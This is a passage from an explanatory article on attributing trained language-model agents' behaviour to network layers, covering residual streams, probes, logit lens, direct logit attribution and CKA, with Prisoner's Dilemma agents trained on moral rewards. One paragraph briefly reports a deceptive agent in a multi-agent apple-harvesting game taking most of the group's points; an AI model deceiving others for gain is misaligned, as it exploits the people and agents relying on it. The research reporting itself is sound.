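# Attributing the behaviour of trained agents to specific network layers

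## Layers, components and agents trained on different rewards

Layer attribution means explaining a neural network's behaviour by pointing to one of its layers. Most of the networks concerned are language models, which compute how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Researchers can train such a model further on a game, with a numerical reward for each move, and then call it an agent. Two agents that start from the same model but train on different rewards come to play differently, and some explanations locate the difference in particular layers. According to one such account, late "decision" layers make one agent forgiving, while early "context" layers make another pursue the players' combined earnings.

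Judging an answer like that takes some knowledge of what a layer does, and of what the agents actually learned.

### From a prompt to a move

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position holds one vector, which the layers change one after another. Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and uses vectors of 2,304 numbers, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025).

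Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

A layer, meaning one block of the transformer, adds to the stream twice. Its attention heads go first (Gemma2-2b-it has eight per layer, working in parallel). A head computes how strongly each position should draw on each earlier position, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are therefore the parts that move information along the text. If the middle of a prompt states that the opponent defected, some head has to carry that fact to the end of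 the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The feed-forward block, or MLP, comes second and works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of intermediate values, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and maps the result back to the original size. In symbols, with h(l) for the residual stream entering layer l:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here attention(l) is the sum of what the heads add, and the feed-forward block computes MLP(l) from h(l) + attention(l). The update only adds to h(l), so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, what a layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it, for instance by adding its negative.

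After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix (the "unembedding") and gets one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. For an agent in a two-move game only two of these scores matter, and researchers usually work with the gap between them:

d = logit(cooperate) − logit(defect)

If the model must pick one of the two moves, the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is more informative than the move because an experiment can shift it considerably without changing the choice. The name of a move may span several tokens. If the model splits "action1" into "action" and "1", the comparison should be made at the position where the two names first differ.

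Why do people talk about layers as if each had its own share in a decision? The arithmetic invites it. Unrolling the update over the 26 layers of Gemma2-2b-it, numbered 0 to 25, gives

h(26) = h(0) + attention(0) + MLP(0) + … + attention(25) + MLP(25)

and d is very nearly this sum multiplied by a single fixed vector, the difference between the output matrix's entries for the two moves. So d splits into 53 pieces, one for the original token and two for each layer. Each piece is a number that pushes towards cooperation or towards defection.

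The word "nearly" is needed because the model rescales the whole vector by its size before the final multiplication, so the pieces are not fully independent of each other. Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) also describes a smooth cap that keeps the final logits between −30 and 30. The cap never changes which of two moves scores higher, but it shrinks the gap between them. For example, raw scores of 20 and 18 become about 17.5 and 16.1.

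A bigger problem is that the 53 numbers measure only direct effects, so a layer with a direct contribution of zero can still be indispensable. Layer 3, for example, may add nothing that bears directly on the two moves but still supply information that layer 20 needs to favour one of them. Elhage and colleagues describe such implicit connections as virtual weights, which run through the residual stream and can link any two layers, even if they aren't adjacent.

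### The Prisoner's Dilemma and four kinds of agent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below list the agent's points first. They come from *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), which also supplies the main example here.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
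| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating, whether the opponent cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating. In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly, so a player can respond to what the other did last time. A well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, copies the opponent's previous move.

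Tennant and colleagues trained copies of Gemma2-2b-it to play this game, mostly against a tit-for-tat opponent. The prompt gave the payoff table and the previous round's moves. It called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma or cooperation, so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the game. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-reward outputs more likely.

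The kinds of agent differed only in their reward. Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it respects a norm, in this case "do not defect against someone who has just cooperated". Utilitarian ethics judges it by the welfare of everyone affected. In the table, r_M and r_O are the points that the agent M and its opponent O score in the round, a_M(t) is the agent's current move, a_O(t−1) is the opponent's previous move, and ξ is a fixed penalty. Every agent's reward also included a penalty for any output other than the two permitted moves.

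| Agent | Reward | Learned play against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Game (selfish) | r_M | Defects |
| Deontological | −ξ if a_M(t) = D and a_O(t−1) = C; otherwise 0 | Almost never defects against a cooperator, and prefers cooperation in general |
| Utilitarian | r_M + r_O | Reaches mutual cooperation |
| Game + deontological | r_M − ξ if a_M(t) = D and a_O(t−1) = C; otherwise r_M | Cooperates about half the time, but avoids defecting against a cooperator |

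When Tennant and colleagues trained two learning models against each other, the selfish and deontological agents' play changed little, and the other two agents defected slightly more. The researchers also trained some agents on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. These agents partly unlearned their defection. By the end of training, they cooperated less than agents trained on the moral reward for all 1,000 episodes, but the two groups played similarly in later tests.

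The deontological agent's reward after an opponent's defection is 0 whichever move it makes, so it was not rewarded for forgiveness, meaning cooperation after the other player has defected (studies measure this in different ways). It came to prefer cooperation anyway. The utilitarian reward does encourage forgiveness, because cooperating instead of defecting raises the joint score from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects and from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates. Anyone who finds a "forgiveness layer" in the deontological agent is therefore explaining a by-product of its training, since the agent directly rewarded for forgiving is the utilitarian one, labelled "collective welfare".

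The labels may also make the learned behaviour sound more general than it is. "The forgiving agent" is shorthand for a model that tends to make a certain move when it gets a certain kind of prompt. Tennant and colleagues report that some of the learned strategies carried over to other games with a similar payoff table. In *Pedagogical Games*, a later study of the same kind of training, models that had played only numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on public goods games, in which several players pay into a common pot, and never after training on pairwise games of reciprocity.

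How the training altered the weights (the numbers that define the network) matters too. The software list of Tennant and colleagues includes peft, a library for fine-tuning a model without touching most of its weights. The best-known method in it is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product joins it:

W′ = W + BA

A square matrix W with 2,304 rows has about 5.3 million entries. At a rank of 16 (the width of B and the height of A), the two thin matrices have about 74,000 in total. Two agents made this way from one model are convenient to compare because they share every W exactly and differ only in their BA terms. These differences are not enough to locate the source of a behaviour, because developers commonly put adapters in every layer, and a small change in an early layer alters the input to all the layers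 after it.

### Five claims in one sentence

Someone comparing the deontological and utilitarian agents might conclude that late layers make the first one forgiving and early layers make the second one maximise collective welfare. Published accounts of related behaviours follow a similar pattern. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a layer's activations, on models playing repeated games. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, the opponent's type suddenly became easier to recover around layer 30, and the model's coming action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. These results could easily be read as showing that the model processes context first and decides later.

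*CoSToM* (2026) locates social information in much earlier layers. In two models, its probes recovered the beliefs, desires and intentions of people in a dialogue best from the shallow layers, a pattern the paper calls "early layer primacy". Accuracy can be low even at the best layer, though. In a negotiation task, the probes recovered desires best from layer 2, with an accuracy of about 37%.

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) give the most explicit account of this type, for a much smaller network. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, they trained a two-layer transformer on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. They located the model's bias against criminals in layer 0 and its preference for humans over animals in layer 1. They suggested that the network recognises criminal status immediately from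 a single character, whereas distinguishing humans from animals requires comparing several. They also proposed reducing the bias against criminals by altering the attention head they had identified. Their evidence was a score for each head, the variance of its attention weights multiplied by the strength of their correlation with the bias. The score is calculated without switching any heads off, so a high score does not show whether a head drives the bias or follows something else that does.

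A sentence such as "layer 20 makes the deontological agent forgiving" can carry at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The information is readable at the layer: a simple classifier can tell from layer 20's activations whether the opponent has just defected.
- The layer differs between the agents: on the same prompt, layer 20 pushes harder towards cooperation in the deontological agent than in the utilitarian one.
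- The layer is needed: if researchers replace layer 20's output with an average value, the deontological agent forgives less often.
- The layer is sufficient: if they copy its activity into a run in which the agent would have retaliated, the agent cooperates.
- The layer is specific: disabling it harms forgiveness more than it harms comparable behaviour, such as returning an opponent's cooperation.

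Being able to read information from a layer is weak evidence that the layer uses it, because the residual stream carries information forward from earlier layers. Once a head has copied "the opponent defected" to the final position, a probe may find it in every later layer, including layers that do nothing with it. *Decoded but Unused*, by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, gives a clear example. Language models change their moral verdict when someone describes the same event differently. In a pretrained model, before any instruction tuning, the framing was already readable from the activations but had no causal effect on the model's judgment. In the instruction-tuned version it did have an effect, and the alignment between framing and judgment was 8.4 times larger at the same layer. A probe for framing would have succeeded in both models without detecting the change in how the rest of the network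 used the information.

Even when a component does affect a decision, how accurately a classifier can read the decision from it is a poor guide to the size of that effect. In a separate experiment on their small network, Goel and colleagues selected 45 of the 256 neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 1. A classifier could use these neurons' contributions to recover which side the model's own moral weights favoured 95% of the time. Yet removing the neurons lowered the model's agreement with those weights only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Removing random groups of the same size had almost no effect, which suggests that the selected neurons do contribute. But always giving the more common answer would score 77.7%, so the model lost only about 9% of its advantage over that baseline.

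Interventions on whole layers can give stronger results. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) removed a bias acquired in fine-tuning by restoring a few layers' activations from the pretrained model. This is evidence that those layers were needed for the bias, but they may also serve many other judgments. The same uncertainty applies to agents labelled "deontological" and "utilitarian". *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a study of 13 open models, found that each of six moral systems had its own direction in the activations, so an observer could tell them apart. When the researchers intervened, however, one system's direction could substitute for another's to varying degrees. A layer could therefore pass the tests for being readable, needed and sufficient for the deontological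 agent's forgiveness while carrying a general signal of moral approval.

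## Defining forgiveness and collective welfare so that they can be told apart

Researchers look for the layer behind a behaviour by interfering with parts of a network and measuring the effect on, for example, how often the agent cooperates after a defection. If forgiving agents and agents that cooperate with everyone score equally high on this measure, researchers may well identify a layer that has nothing to do with forgiveness.

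Cooperation after a defection has several possible explanations. The agent may cooperate whatever its opponent does. It may pick the move with the highest joint payoff, or the one that will earn it the most over the coming rounds. It may treat the defection as an accident. It may also have lost track of who did what, which is a risk with long prompts.

### Measures of forgiveness

The obvious measure of forgiveness is how often the agent cooperates in the round after its opponent defects. Some researchers count only the rounds after mutual defection, when one player has to cooperate first to restore cooperation. Others look at what the agent does once its opponent has gone back to cooperating. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) takes this last approach, comparing forgiven defections with "penalties", occasions when the opponent tried to make up by cooperating and the model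 kept defecting.

These measures can disagree completely, even about simple strategies. In the table below, grim trigger cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, and otherwise switches.

| Strategy | Next move if it cooperated and the opponent defected | Next move if both defected | Next move if it defected and the opponent cooperated |
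|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Fontana and colleagues count tit-for-tat as forgiving, but it never cooperates straight after an opponent's defection. Win-stay, lose-shift always cooperates after mutual defection, but it keeps defecting if the opponent cooperates while it defects. Its overall rate of cooperation after an opponent's defection depends on the opponent. Against one that always defects, it alternates between the two moves, so the rate is 50%. "Always cooperate" looks the most forgiving by this measure, although it doesn't respond to defection at all.

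That last problem turned up in practice. Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded, in 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. But they also seldom retaliated in those games, and "always cooperate" was the strategy that best described them. Llama 3 resembled grim trigger throughout and cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated. Tit-for-tat succeeds because it is forgiving, retaliatory and reluctant to defect first, and none of the three models was all of these in any one condition.

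Apparent forgiveness also depends on how much of the game's history is in the prompt. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 started defecting within about ten rounds. If the prompt contained the whole history, it then drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. If the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. A count of cooperation after defection would have shown the model with the full history growing steadily more forgiving. Fontana and colleagues suggest instead that Llama 2 had a built-in preference for positive options and trouble using long prompts. When they quizzed the models on the rules and the history, accuracy was 80% to 100% on most kinds of question, so a decent score on such a quiz doesn't rule out trouble using long prompts.

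Newer models can instead cooperate less when they see more history. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds between copies of the same model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% of the time when it could see 80. Replacing the visible history with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the lost cooperation, so the drop came from the history's content rather than its length alone. Forgiveness scores for two agents are therefore comparable only if both saw the same history.

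*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measured agents' return to cooperation after mutual defection. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds, and the software flipped 10% of their moves at random, so neither player could be sure whether a defection was deliberate. An agent that always meant to defect would still appear to cooperate in 10% of rounds, which is a good reason to count intended moves.

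When agents told only to maximise their own payoff could not communicate, they returned to cooperation after mutual defection with a probability of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14). When they could send each other short messages, the probability was 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). In one game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. In a game without messages, each agent kept defecting in retaliation just as the other resumed cooperating, and by round 20 both had stopped cooperating for the rest of the game.

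The model's weights were the same in both conditions. According to Tirapongprasert and colleagues, messages helped because they let an agent tell an honest mistake from exploitation. If so, the agents gained information, but their disposition did not necessarily change. Comparing the network's activity in the two conditions could easily single out the layers that process the message.

The same study also matched the agents to named strategies by replaying each game through the Axelrod library, a collection of Prisoner's Dilemma programs, and scoring how often each program would have made the agent's intended move. The payoff-maximising agents shifted from harsh variants such as two-tits-for-tat, which punishes each defection twice, to forgiving tit-for-tat and similar strategies once they could send messages. Agents with a "benevolent" persona were told not to deceive or take advantage of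 anyone, but they most resembled hard tit-for-tat, which is harsh on defectors, when they could communicate, and meant to cooperate in only 33% of rounds.

Matching can only find strategies that are on the list, and the eight that Fontana and colleagues tried did not include forgiving tit-for-tat. It also needs an opponent that defects often enough. If the opponent defects in 10% of rounds, "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat make the same move about 90% of the time, and an agent's occasional lapses can hide the difference. For work on layers, it is safer to report the cooperation rate for each of the four combinations of previous moves, or better still, the gap between the two moves' logits. An agent that cooperates with everyone then shows a visibly different pattern from one that retaliates and later forgives.

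### When forgiving and maximising welfare are the same move

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (for defecting against a cooperator), R (mutual cooperation), P (mutual defection) and S (for cooperating with a defector). In the game that Tennant and colleagues used for training, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, cooperating adds 2 points to collective welfare, the players' joint payoff, whatever the opponent does.

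In a single round, an agent that maximises collective welfare and a forgiving agent will both cooperate with a defector, so no amount of data from this game can distinguish them.

Changing S to −5 can separate forgiveness from concern for collective welfare. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, since T > R > P > S, but the joint payoff for cooperating with a defector is now 4 − 5 = −1, compared with 2 for mutual defection. A welfare maximiser should therefore defect against a defector, while a forgiving agent may go on cooperating. The two joint payoffs are equal when S = −2, so researchers could lower S in steps and see whether the agent switches to defection at that point.

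Three details can spoil the test. Forgiveness is a response to the opponent's last move, whereas the joint payoff depends on its current move, which the agent cannot see. Suppose the opponent will cooperate this time with probability p. With S = −5, the agent's cooperation changes the expected joint payoff by

7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3

This is positive whenever p is above 0.3. A welfare maximiser that gives a past defector a 40% chance of reforming should therefore cooperate, just like the forgiving agent. To tell the two apart, the prompt has to make clear that the opponent will defect again.

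The prompt should also say that this is the last round, because future rounds give other agents a reason to make peace. Take a player stuck in mutual defection with a tit-for-tat opponent. In the original game, returning to cooperation costs the player 1 point now (0 instead of 1) and gains it 2 points in every later round (3 instead of 1). If δ is the chance that the game continues after each round, making peace for good beats defecting for good when

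3δ/(1 − δ) > 1/(1 − δ)

or δ > 1/3. A purely selfish player would forgive under those conditions. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their agents that the chance of another round was 70%, and R, P and S had the same values in their game, so some of the forgiveness they measured could be ordinary self-interest. Even with S = −5, a welfare maximiser facing tit-for-tat should make peace if δ is above 3/7, or about 43%.

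The third difficulty is that lowering S to −5 means the agent loses 6 points instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector, and a forgiving agent might defect to avoid that loss. Changing the opponent's payoffs instead of the agent's avoids this problem. If the opponent gets 4 points for mutual defection instead of 1, the joint payoff is 5 for mutual defection and still 4 for cooperating with a defector. The agent still loses only 1 point by forgiving, so an agent that switches to defection in this version is probably responding to the joint payoff.

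The agent that Tennant and colleagues trained on the joint payoff does badly on this kind of test. It kept cooperating in a game where mutual defection has the highest joint payoff. This is because cooperating always added 2 points to its reward in training, so a model that learned to choose the cooperative move got the same reward as one that learned to add up payoffs. Swapping the names of the moves or the order of the payoff table also changed how the agents played, so what they learned was partly tied to wording and layout. A layer that drives this agent's cooperation might play no part in computing anyone's welfare.

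More cooperation does not guarantee more collective welfare. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a four-player game in which each agent either harvested apples or cleaned up the waste that stops apples from growing. Cleaning is the cooperative move, but two cleaners per round are enough to keep the waste from building up. When the agents could exchange messages, three benevolent agents and one payoff-maximising agent earned a combined 8.67 points per round, less than the 9.19 they earned without messages, because they cleaned too much and left apples on the trees. When a deceptive agent replaced the payoff-maximising one, the total was 11.27, of which the deceptive agent earned 7.13. Ranking these groups by their rate of cleaning would therefore give the wrong order for collective welfare.

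### What a penalty for betrayal leaves open

An agent that always cooperates never incurs the deontological penalty for betraying a cooperator, and neither does one locked in mutual defection with tit-for-tat, so both receive the same reward.

How such an agent treats a defector therefore depends on other things, such as the original model's habits and chance events in training. The deontological agent's general preference for cooperation during training looks like forgiveness, but when Tennant and colleagues tested it later, it mostly defected after a defection. Both results are possible because a tit-for-tat opponent only defects if the agent has defected first. An agent that usually cooperates seldom meets a defection in training, so its overall cooperation rate provides very little evidence of how it would respond to one. Researchers who relied on the training curve could look for the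 source of a behaviour that the agent hardly shows.

A small comparison supports this. moralgym, the publisher of a set of fine-tuned game-playing models, trained Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the same reward, which combined the game's payoff with a penalty for defecting against a cooperator. The Gemma model always copied the opponent's previous move. The Mistral model cooperated 94% of the time after mutual cooperation and 100% of the time after the other three possible outcomes. The reward favours Gemma's play, since defecting against a defector carries no penalty and earns more points. Mistral's forgiveness went against the reward, probably because the model was already forgiving before training and 70 training steps did not change that. The evidence is weak, since it comes from one model of each kind and one type of test, but it shows that models trained on the same reward can treat a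 defector in opposite ways.

### Whether the behaviour carries over

If a model is forgiving only in the game it trained on, "forgiveness" is too broad a name for what it learned, and a layer that controls this behaviour should be described as a layer for playing that game. Tennant and colleagues found that some strategies carried over to other games, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that those games are too similar to the training game to establish generalisation.

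In the much harder test of *Pedagogical Games*, training on pairwise games of reciprocity did not help, and training on public goods games helped only when the complexity of the training environment suited the model's capability. On this evidence, forgiveness learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pairwise game of reciprocity, may well be little more than a way of playing such games.

Forgiveness and concern for the group may be different things to learn. In a pairwise game, a player can punish a defector by withholding cooperation. Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that in a public goods game everyone shares the benefit, whether or not they contributed. A player therefore can't punish a defector this way, and rarely has to decide how to treat any particular defector.

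Transfer between games does not by itself show what has transferred. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, using a low-rank adapter, on samples of reasoning from a public goods game. They selected samples that considered long-term consequences, regardless of the move that followed, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. With 80 past rounds visible, the adapter raised cooperation by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points in four games, three of which it had not been trained on.

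That is impressive generalisation, but probably not of forgiveness. The agents were told in their prompts to aim for long-term reward and that there was a 99% chance of another round. Under those conditions, even a selfish player will cooperate if it looks ahead. Announcing the last round would help to distinguish forgiveness from planning, since an agent that cooperates for future earnings should then stop cooperating. If the agent does stop, a layer that carries the adapter's effect is more likely to be involved in planning than in forgiving.

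## Reading a layer without changing it

The least compute-intensive way to look for the layer behind forgiveness is to run the agent on its usual prompts, record the activations at every layer and analyse the recordings afterwards. Most such analyses use one of four methods. Probes, the logit lens and direct logit attribution work on a single model, while centred kernel alignment compares two.

### Probes

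A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and turns it into a probability. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the opponent defected in the last round, the formula is

p = σ(w · h(l) + b)

Here h(l) is the residual stream at layer l and one chosen token position, w and b are values the researchers fit, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers record activations for prompts whose answers they know, fit the probe on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 70% of the examples for fitting and 30% for testing, and averages the results over five random seeds. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

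A high point on the curve supports only the first of the five claims, that the information is readable at that layer. But a probe can score well without using any information from the layer. If the opponent defects in 80% of the prompts, a probe that always predicts "defected" is right 80% of the time. Many researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes.

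The choice of token position matters too. Tennant and colleagues' prompts state the opponent's previous move, so a probe for that move will succeed at the token that distinguishes "action1" from "action2" even before the first layer. Success at the final position, where the agent picks its own move, is more informative because an attention head must have carried the information there.

### The logit lens

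The logit lens needs no fitted classifier, because it applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer. With u_C and u_D for the output matrix's entries for "cooperate" and "defect", the reading at layer l is

lens(l) = (u_C − u_D) · norm(h(l))

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer. The result is the gap between the two moves that the model would produce if it skipped all the remaining layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used such readings to follow how a model's answers to questions about family relationships develop from layer to layer. Researchers have drawn similar curves for models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

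If the curve stays flat until layer 20 and then climbs, the agent may have chosen its move at layer 20, or it may have chosen earlier and held the choice in a form that the output matrix cannot read. Training fits the output matrix to the final layer and, as Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, doesn't require the middle layers to use a compatible format. The agent could therefore have settled on its move by layer 12, with layer 20 only converting it into a readable format. Training a probe at each layer to predict the agent's eventual move can help distinguish these cases. If the probe succeeds at layer 12 while the logit lens is still flat, the climb at layer 20 doesn't mark the first appearance of the choice.

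Like a probe, the logit lens provides evidence about what can be read from a layer. It trains no classifier, so a good result can't be due to overfitting one, but a bad result may only mean that the layer represents information in a different format from the final layer.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the usual name for splitting the final gap into one piece per component, as in the 53-piece sum for Gemma2-2b-it. If component c adds the vector a(c) to the residual stream at the final position, its contribution is

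contribution(c) = (u_C − u_D) · (g × a(c)) / s

where s is the size of the whole vector after the last layer and g is a list of fixed weights, one per number, that belongs to the final rescaling. Researchers take s from the actual run and treat it as a constant, so that the pieces add up exactly to the raw gap. If every reading uses the same s, a layer's contribution is also the amount by which the logit lens curve rises or falls across that layer.

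This method can support the second claim, that a layer differs between two agents. Suppose that after a defection the gap is 1.2 in one agent and −0.4 in another, and that layer 20 contributes 1.0 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Layer 20 then directly accounts for 0.9 of the difference of 1.6. But training may not have changed layer 20 itself, since changes in earlier layers also alter its input. Removing layer 20 also might not lower the first agent's gap by 1.0, because the later layers would receive a different input and might contribute different amounts.

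The same numbers can also be evidence that a layer is not specific to one behaviour. If layer 20 also contributes 1.0 when the opponent has just cooperated, it promotes cooperation in general, and "forgiveness layer" is the wrong name for it. This check takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to run it before any experiment that alters the network.

### Centred kernel alignment

Comparing the activations of two different models number by number makes no sense, since the 50th number in one model's vectors has no particular relation to the 50th in the other's. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing patterns across texts. Researchers feed the same m texts to both models and stack the resulting vectors into two matrices, X and Y, with one row per text. After subtracting the mean from each column, they compute

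CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the linear version, the most common one. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when texts that have similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. The two models can have different numbers of layers and vectors of different lengths.

For two agents trained from the same model, a low CKA score at some layer is evidence that the layer's representations differ, which is a version of the second claim. It doesn't show that the difference affects any move. A high score doesn't rule out an important difference, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. Two agents could score 0.99 and still differ along the one direction that determines whether they cooperate or defect.

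The largest study to connect CKA with cooperation is *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, by Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026). They paired 23 open models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, in all 276 possible combinations, including each model with itself. They fed the models 1,000 passages from WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles), recorded the activations at the last token, computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and averaged the results. Most of these comparisons are between layers at different depths, so a model paired with itself scores less than 1. The scores ranged from 0.106, for two sizes of Gemma 3, to 0.92, for Phi-4 paired with itself.

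The pairs then played eight games. Four measured cooperation in a broad sense:

- In word guessing, one model gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word.
- In the public goods game, the common pot grows by 30% before the two players split it equally.
- In divide-a-dollar, each player names a share, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than a dollar.
- In the Keynesian Beauty Contest, each player tries to name two thirds of the average of both players' numbers.

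The other four were creative tasks, such as writing a haiku, in which the researchers measured novelty.

For each game they fitted the regression

Y(i, j) = α + β × CKA(i, j) + u(i) + v(j) + ε

where Y is the outcome for models i and j. The terms u and v absorb the tendency of some models to do well or badly with any partner, and β is the association of interest. More similar pairs cooperated better in all four games. Correct guesses, for instance, rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pair. The creative work of similar pairs was less novel.

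Potter and colleagues checked several other explanations. Similar models might simply make similar choices, so the researchers controlled for how far apart the two players' choices were. The association held in the public goods game and divide-a-dollar but not in the Beauty Contest. It also held when the researchers controlled for the gap between the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though again not clearly in the Beauty Contest (p = 0.064). In a third analysis, they accounted for whether the models were identical, belonged to the same family or split text into tokens in the same way, and for how much they differed in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor of cooperation.

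That part of the study is fairly convincing, but the part about layers is weaker. Potter and colleagues divided each model's layers into early, middle and late thirds, computed CKA within each third, and ran a separate regression for each. They report that the early layers consistently have the strongest effect. The table gives their coefficients for the cooperation games, with each coefficient divided by its standard error in brackets. The standard errors are calculated from the published confidence intervals.

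| Game | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 10.5 (7.8) | 4.5 (7.9) | 3.5 (7.6) |
| Public goods | 73.3 (5.0) | 32.8 (4.3) | 30.1 (4.6) |
| Divide-a-dollar | 0.60 (3.7) | 0.29 (3.8) | 0.14 (2.3) |
| Beauty Contest | 21.8 (2.4) | 12.1 (2.6) | 14.2 (3.4) |

The coefficients are largest for the early layers in every row, but they are not on a common scale. Each one is the change in the outcome per unit of CKA. If CKA varies less across model pairs in the early layers than in the late layers, an equally strong association will produce a larger coefficient for the early layers. Potter and colleagues rescaled their predictors to a common range when they compared similarity with the four facts about each pair, but the coefficients for the layer groups are in raw units.

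Dividing each coefficient by its standard error removes the units and most of the early layers' lead. The three groups are then nearly equal in word guessing, and the late layers lead in the Beauty Contest. For one measure of novelty, the number of distinct fictional biographies, the late layers have the largest coefficient even in raw units. A fair comparison would standardise the three similarity scores and put them into one regression, since pairs with similar early layers probably tend to have similar late layers too.

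Potter and colleagues suggest that the early layers matter because similar pairs share "lexical–semantic grounding", roughly a common understanding of what words mean. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and the ranking of layers it explains may not exist. They also measured similarity on Wikipedia text rather than during play, and between different models rather than within one, so the study can't show that early layers make any particular agent care about collective welfare.

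### Looking for moral neurons

Another way to read a network is to label its neurons and see which ones are active. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, did this for 54 moral prompts, 31 of them variants of the trolley problem. They used Transluce, a platform that supplies a machine-written description of what each neuron responds to. For each prompt they ranked the active neurons by a normalised activation score and marked those whose descriptions concerned ethics.

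For each group of prompts, about 5% of the neurons on the lists had an ethics label, and the average layer of these neurons was between 15.1 and 15.7. The midpoint of the model's 32 layers is 15.5, counting from 0, so neurons spread broadly across the whole network would give about the same average, and these results are not evidence of a specific ethics layer.

Rankings varied more, with the first ethics-labelled neuron typically coming third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others. This difference depended heavily on one neuron in layer 16, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. When Dasdan and colleagues removed its ethics label, the typical position in the trolley prompts fell to sixth or seventh.

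The set included a Prisoner's Dilemma prompt. None of its ten highest-ranked neurons had an ethics label, and the top descriptions related to gaming. A neuron whose description contains no moral vocabulary can still carry morally relevant information, so Dasdan and colleagues warn against inferences such as that the model treats the dilemma as a game and not as a moral question. The activation scores also combine the prompt with the model's reply, so an active "ethics" neuron may only reflect moral language in the answer. The paper lists causal contribution as "not measured here" and leaves it to experiments that patch, ablate or clamp the neurons.

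### Readable but unused

The best evidence on how often a good reading misleads comes from studies that read a network and then intervened on it. Most of them used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with a known formula. They trained small ten-layer transformers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit in position D. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, for example, the answer is 15. The textbook method is

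answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

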